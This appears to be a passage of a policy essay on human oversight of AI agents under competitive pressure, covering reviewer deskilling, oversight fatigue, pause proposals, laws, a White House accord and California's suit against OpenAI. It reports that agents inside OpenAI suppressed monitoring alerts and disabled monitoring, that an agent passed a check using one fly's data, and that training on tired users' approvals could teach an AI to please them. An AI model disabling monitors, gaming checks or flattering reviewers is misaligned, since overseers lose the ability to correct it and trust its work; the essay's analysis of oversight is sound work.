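|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. It may also matter that the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, who perhaps never relied on it. A person who oversees agents every day is more like the Polish doctors.

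The evidence is one observational study on one side and one moderate-sized trial on the other. AI seems to help while it is in use. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. But an overseer's own skill matters most when the AI is wrong, so even a small loss of skill would be more serious in oversight than these averages suggest.

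*The Institutional Window* uses a simple model to estimate how much practice would prevent a loss. People must do a share h of the cases themselves to keep their skill constant, where

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Here γ is how fast unused skill fades, φ is how fast people learn from the AI's failures, and π is how often the AI fails. Suppose, for illustration, that φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people need to work half of all cases without its help. If it fails in 1%, they need to work 91% without it. As the AI improves, ordinary work provides fewer lessons, so the company has to provide them deliberately. The percentages depend on the assumed rates, but in the model the share of cases people need to work unaided rises as the AI improves, as long as they learn less from confirming a correct answer than from diagnosing a mistake.

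### The case against relying on a person in the loop

Two publications from the summer of 2026 argue that putting a person in the loop often fails. Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society co-wrote both, so they aren't independent of each other.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and approve one step after another. Users get tired and start approving without reading. With less practice, they also lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

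Mitchell and colleagues add that user fatigue could also harm the AI's training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training could lead the AI to produce more of both, and users would then check even less closely. The AI would be learning to please a weak judge, in this case the tired user. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and don't show that it has happened.

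They recommend six kinds of practice and think companies should combine them.

| Kind of practice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Fewer and better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Checks on the reviewing itself | Planted errors, and alerts when reviews get shorter but approvals don't fall |
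| Training | Regular work without AI |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Roles | Reviewers have the right expertise, don't gain from approving and have no output targets |

They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of surveillance, that reviewers may start working to score well on the measure, and that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. The main weakness is that nobody has yet tested the whole combination on people who oversee agents. Much of the evidence comes from older automation, essay writing and users' self-reports.

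Critics could say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action. That difference is real, but the critics get some support from the Norwegian trial and from Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, in which unassisted raters got better with practice. Overseeing AI probably doesn't always wear people down. It depends on whether the job has them judge for themselves or just click "approve".

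In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) focus on whether people can understand what they are overseeing. They argue that a person overseeing an agent needs to know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in early enough. Companies mostly provide buttons for stepping in, but a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has been doing. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about US presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

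Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why checking the answer isn't enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers noticed only when they reviewed how it had reached the result. Reading every step would be too slow, but a well-chosen signal can help. In another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks, so he could see at a glance if something had gone wrong.

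Passi and Singh want builders of agents to offer this kind of selective view, and to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. They want organisations that deploy agents to secure access to logs after an incident, and to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Otherwise, overseers take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. These proposals are sensible, though a signal like the leg plot requires an expert who knows in advance what could go wrong.

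### What speed causes and what competition adds

Much of this would happen without competition. A developer with no rivals would still have agents that write faster than people read, reviewers who get tired, and an AI that makes too few mistakes to hold their attention. The Polish doctors weren't under competitive pressure, and people merge unread code into many public software projects that have no commercial rival.

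Competition affects what a company does when its reviewers can't keep up with its AI. In the workload example, the company could hire about 157 more reviewers, improve its monitor, spend 75 seconds on each case or let its agents do less. The extra reviewers would be about 3% of a workforce the size of Anthropic's. The company could probably afford their wages, but it may be hard to find that many people who can judge an AI researcher's work. Slowing the agents to the reviewers' pace would delay a monopolist somewhat, but a company in a close race could lose its lead.

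The same is true of practices that preserve skill. Suppose AI makes engineers four times as productive, the median estimate in Anthropic's March poll. A company that has them work without it one day in a five-day week loses 15% of their output (17 units of work instead of 20). The benefit would come years later, if at all, and customers would never see it, so competition is most likely to remove this kind of safeguard.

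Competition also shapes the tools. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. A seller that adds friction, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, risks losing customers to one that doesn't. But customers notice bugs, which gives sellers a reason to improve automated review.

The data on unread code don't separate the effects of speed from those of competition, because Faros compared teams by AI use, not by how much competition they faced. Osmani's account, in which nobody chose to stop reviewing, fits speed better. Competition more plausibly explains why a company that notices the problem wouldn't slow down to fix it.

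### What would settle the question

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most existing research is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial tasks, rather than observation of real oversight. The planted-error test proposed for oversight assistants would be more realistic, and researchers could repeat it with different numbers of cases for each reviewer. To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%, they would need a little under 300 planted errors at each workload. The results would show how quickly accuracy falls as the workload rises, and a developer could use them to work out how many reviewers a given volume of agent work requires.

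A longer trial could test for loss of skill. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to use AI as usual, to use it with the practices Mitchell and colleagues recommend, or to work without it. They would test everyone's unaided judgement before the trial, monthly during it, and some months after AI use ended. If unaided skill fell during the trial and then recovered, both colonoscopy studies could be right.

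Developers could help measure how competition affects human review by publishing the volume of agents' work each month, the number of reviewers, the median time per case and the share of high-risk changes that a person read. New models tend to raise the volume suddenly, so outsiders could see whether a company then hired reviewers, cut the time per case or held the agents back. They could also compare companies with government laboratories and charities that use the same agents but face no competitors. If the share of work read by people fell equally in both groups, the agents' speed would be the likely cause, and rules that only ease the race wouldn't restore human review. If it fell mainly in the companies, and most sharply after a rival's launch, reducing competitive pressure would probably help.

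## Whether laws and agreements can relieve the competitive pressure

Oversight puts a company behind its rivals only if they don't do it too. Suppose two AI developers have 100,000 chips each, and thorough oversight uses 10% of them. If only one developer does it, that developer has 90,000 chips left for building its next model, while its rival has 100,000. If a law requires both to do it, each has 90,000, so both progress a little more slowly but neither falls behind. A penalty for cutting oversight has the same effect in this example if it is large and likely enough.

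But a law won't reach every competitor. Suppose a third developer, in another country, has 50,000 chips and ignores the rule. The two leaders' advantage over it shrinks from 2 times to 1.8 times, which they can probably tolerate. If they agreed to halve their research instead, the advantage would vanish. A common duty to oversee AI can therefore work even if a few competitors ignore it, whereas a joint slowdown needs almost every serious competitor to take part.

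### Calls for the option to slow down

On 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most capable AI. It reasoned that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects, but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause when the others did if such checks existed. It did promise to research the systems needed and to organise discussions about them.

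Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, thinks Anthropic wants people to discuss an option it doesn't plan to take. He may be right, since Anthropic gives up nothing until rivals agree. But if there were a way to verify a pause, Anthropic would have to accept or refuse in public, so whether anyone develops such a method matters more than whether Anthropic is sincere.

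"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading developers, followed on 28 July. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not specify the tools or ask any company to slow down now.

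The first version had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The following shares of employees who signed come from an early count that thezvi reproduces, which took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

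| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis.

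The letter is some of the best direct testimony that developers feel unable to slow down alone. It isn't proof, because people who are racing have an obvious reason to describe the race as forced on them. Signing it committed nobody to anything. Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, complained that the wording played down the danger, while thezvi thought the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures.

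On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

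### What an agreement would need

An agreement to slow down needs a shared trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have used tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

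It is harder to measure when a pause should begin than to agree on the principle. In August it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold for faster research, and only its own duties were at stake. If passing the threshold had stopped the whole industry, every competitor would have had a reason to contest the calculation. An agreement therefore also needs someone to rule on disputes and decide when work can resume, as Anthropic acknowledged.

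Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic compares it to arms control and says that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. It cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but inspectors can't tell from outside what it is computing. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Automated research would be even harder to detect, because it consists largely of AI agents writing code and running small experiments.

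| What an agreement needs | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common trigger | Each developer's own thresholds |
| A rule for resuming, and someone to decide | Nothing |
| Checks inside the companies | Promises of access from Anthropic and OpenAI, and of outside audits from six companies |
| A way to find hidden training or research | No working system |
| Rivals abroad | No agreement with Chinese developers |
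| Legal permission for rivals to coordinate | A request from Amodei for an antitrust waiver |

These gaps matter less for a shared duty of oversight, which doesn't require anyone to stop. An auditor who can read a company's monitoring records can check whether the monitor was running without knowing how fast the company's research is going.

### The laws in force

Some laws already impose a common duty, but they apply at different points. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, to design them so that a person can interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained, competent people to oversee them.

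These duties apply at the point of use, and the act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so they would not have covered OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July. The act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but mainly for models they offer in Europe. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

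California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers risks from AI use inside the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework, regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

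Neither state's law specifies how a developer must oversee its agents. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works for OpenAI, explains in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that both laws leave the safeguards to the companies and provide no way to check in advance whether they follow their own plans. The first public dispute came quickly, in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). OpenAI denied it. Ball writes that people argued about the release on the internet because there was no auditor to consult.

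The fines are also small for companies of this size. If launching a month early is worth $100 million to a developer, a $1 million fine won't change its decision even if the state is certain to catch it. A company can also rewrite its framework before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. SB 53 makes companies keep their current promises, but it doesn't stop competition from weakening them.

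### The White House Accord

On 29 September the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four kinds of protection:

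- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This reaches further into a developer's work than any of the laws because it covers training, but it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the companies don't have to publish their audit results.

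*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, choose an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

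Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and the accord sets no deadline for completing an audit. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Each company can therefore choose the firm that judges it, as borrowers do with credit rating agencies. The accord would be much stronger if someone other than the company picked the auditor.

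The table compares the main rules. None of them requires a person to review any particular action by a developer's own agents.

| Rule | Where it requires oversight | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | At the point of use | Yes, with a proposed delay |
| SB 53 | Inside the developer, through plans and reports | Yes, since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Inside the developer, through plans and reports | Yes, from January 2027 |
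| White House Accord | Inside the developer, during training and use | No |

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and he blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office argues OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both grounds are much older than AI regulation. SB 53 defines a reportable incident largely by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

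Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

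A court order would bind only OpenAI, so at first it would raise OpenAI's costs but not its rivals'. But if the court decides that testing a dangerous model without adequate monitoring is a public nuisance, every developer in California would have to expect the same treatment. Losing profits would also cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. The allegations are unproven, and a ruling could take years, during which developers might release several more generations of models.

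The case may also lead other developers to publish less, because part of Bonta's evidence comes from reports that OpenAI chose to publish. A law requiring every developer to disclose the same information would reduce the temptation to withhold it.

### The objection that it would be a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to reduce their industry's output, and a promise among AI companies to improve models more slowly could look like such an agreement. In early September, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a law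 before starting work.

Six days after the essay, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would dictate, which reduces the value of their subscriptions (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

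Competition lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies described their plan badly. He says they could have proposed to develop safety protocols together, with any slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe.

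In a European case, several car makers that had worked together on technology to cut emissions were fined about a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better than the law required. Minimum standards that AI companies write together could likewise become the most that any of them does. This is a good reason to have someone else write the standards, or at least to let companies compete to exceed them.

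A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. This is one argument for the mandatory standards that Pachocki wants. An American antitrust waiver would be a weaker solution because, as *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out, Amodei has nobody to ask for one in Europe.

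### Rivals who don't sign

Altman conceded to his staff that some companies may refuse to slow down. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Chinese developers are the larger gap. American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that Chinese models with downloadable weights are catching up. Amodei's essay also talked of slowing China's progress, which made the plan easy for Chinese critics to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules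 before announcing the guest list.

This objection is strong against a long pause. Without China, American developers could pause for about as long as their lead lasts, and nobody knows exactly how long that is. Ball, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow them. A two-party deal is simpler than a global one, but each side would still have to be able to inspect the other.

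The objection that rules would help China catch up is weak against requiring audits or monitoring. In the chip example, a 10% cost barely affected the lead over a foreign rival. Better monitoring may also help protect that lead, since an agent that escapes control or leaks a company's methods could hand it to a rival. Opponents who cite China against every rule treat a requirement to monitor one's own agents as if it would slow companies as much as a halt.

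### Ball's doubt about written standards

Ball objects that policymakers don't yet know what to require. He wrote in February that he didn't believe officials could design standards that would improve on the developers' own practices, and that trying would probably make safety worse. Technical knowledge is changing quickly, and more capable AI will change which standards are possible. He therefore considered trusting the companies, though not blindly, the best available option.

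Ball wants independent audits of AI developers, modelled on those of company accounts. In the US, private auditors rather than the government inspect companies' books, using accounting principles written by a private body under a public regulator's supervision. Ball estimates that these audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay under $20 million a year. A developer could not very convincingly claim that competition made this unaffordable.

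An audit of AI would probably cost more, because AI has no equivalent of the accounting principles. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the monitor it promised to run, but has no agreed basis for judging whether the monitor was good enough. Checking promises alone might also encourage companies to promise less. But lawmakers could require some things, such as publishing what share of agents' activity the monitor covers, without choosing a technical method. They could also make the requirement expire after two years, which would partly answer Ball's worry that standards go out of date.

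Ball wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, and he signed the letter in July because he thought having no plan for slowing down would be negligent. These positions are compatible because someone can doubt that officials could write good rules today and still want them to prepare for a decision that only a government can enforce.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They evidently don't think their own laws are enough.

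### Whether competitiveness has weakened the rules

The same argument that leads companies to cut oversight can lead governments to require less of it. The clearest example is Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to give the government early access to advanced models. A draft asked for access 90 days before release, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order asks for about a month. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant's account that Trump postponed signing the stricter version after industry objections, including from Sacks. The review process is voluntary, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to ask Trump to publish it.

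A similar pattern occurred in California over a longer period. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo annual independent audits and to be able to shut down their models. OpenAI and others warned that it would drive companies and engineers out of the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither requirement. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it regulated models by their size instead of by how risky their uses were, so fear of losing the industry may not have been decisive.

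Europe's proposed delay was part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive, although the Commission also pointed out that the technical standards weren't ready. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted it as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose an earlier attempt to override state laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

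Concern about competitiveness has therefore probably made several rules weaker than their drafts, most clearly the executive order. But drafts often ask for more than their sponsors expect to get, and the rules are stricter than they were in 2024. California sued OpenAI even though it had a great deal to lose. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus.

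The federal government has also acted severely over security concerns. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that over the summer the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules. These interventions show that a government can stop a leading developer quickly, but they do little to relieve competitive pressure because a company can't rely on its rivals facing the same treatment.

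### What would settle the question

The accord's deadlines allow an early test of its effect. By February 2027 each company could publish who its auditor is, who chose the auditor, which records the auditor can read, which standard the auditor applies, and which problems remain unresolved. Outsiders could then compare the signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. If the signatories audit more of their internal work than they did before, and more than Microsoft and Amazon do, the accord is probably making a difference. If all of them audit about the same amount, the accord has mostly put existing practice in writing.

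Governments could test verification methods before anyone depends on them. A cooperating developer would hide a training run, or a week of automated research, among the ordinary work of its data centres, and inspectors would try to find it. Suppose inspectors had a 30% chance each month of finding a hidden run. They would detect 88% of violations that lasted six months (1 − 0.7⁶) but only 51% of those that lasted two. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a cheater could gain in two months, and automated research may be increasing that gain.

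Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capability research offers another test. Suppose a law made every developer wait 60 days, as Amodei wants. If none of them cut other safety work to make up the time, that would be strong evidence that competition had kept the wait short and that a common rule could lengthen it. If they shortened their tests instead, the law would have shifted the pressure to safety work it didn't cover, and lawmakers would need to audit that work too.
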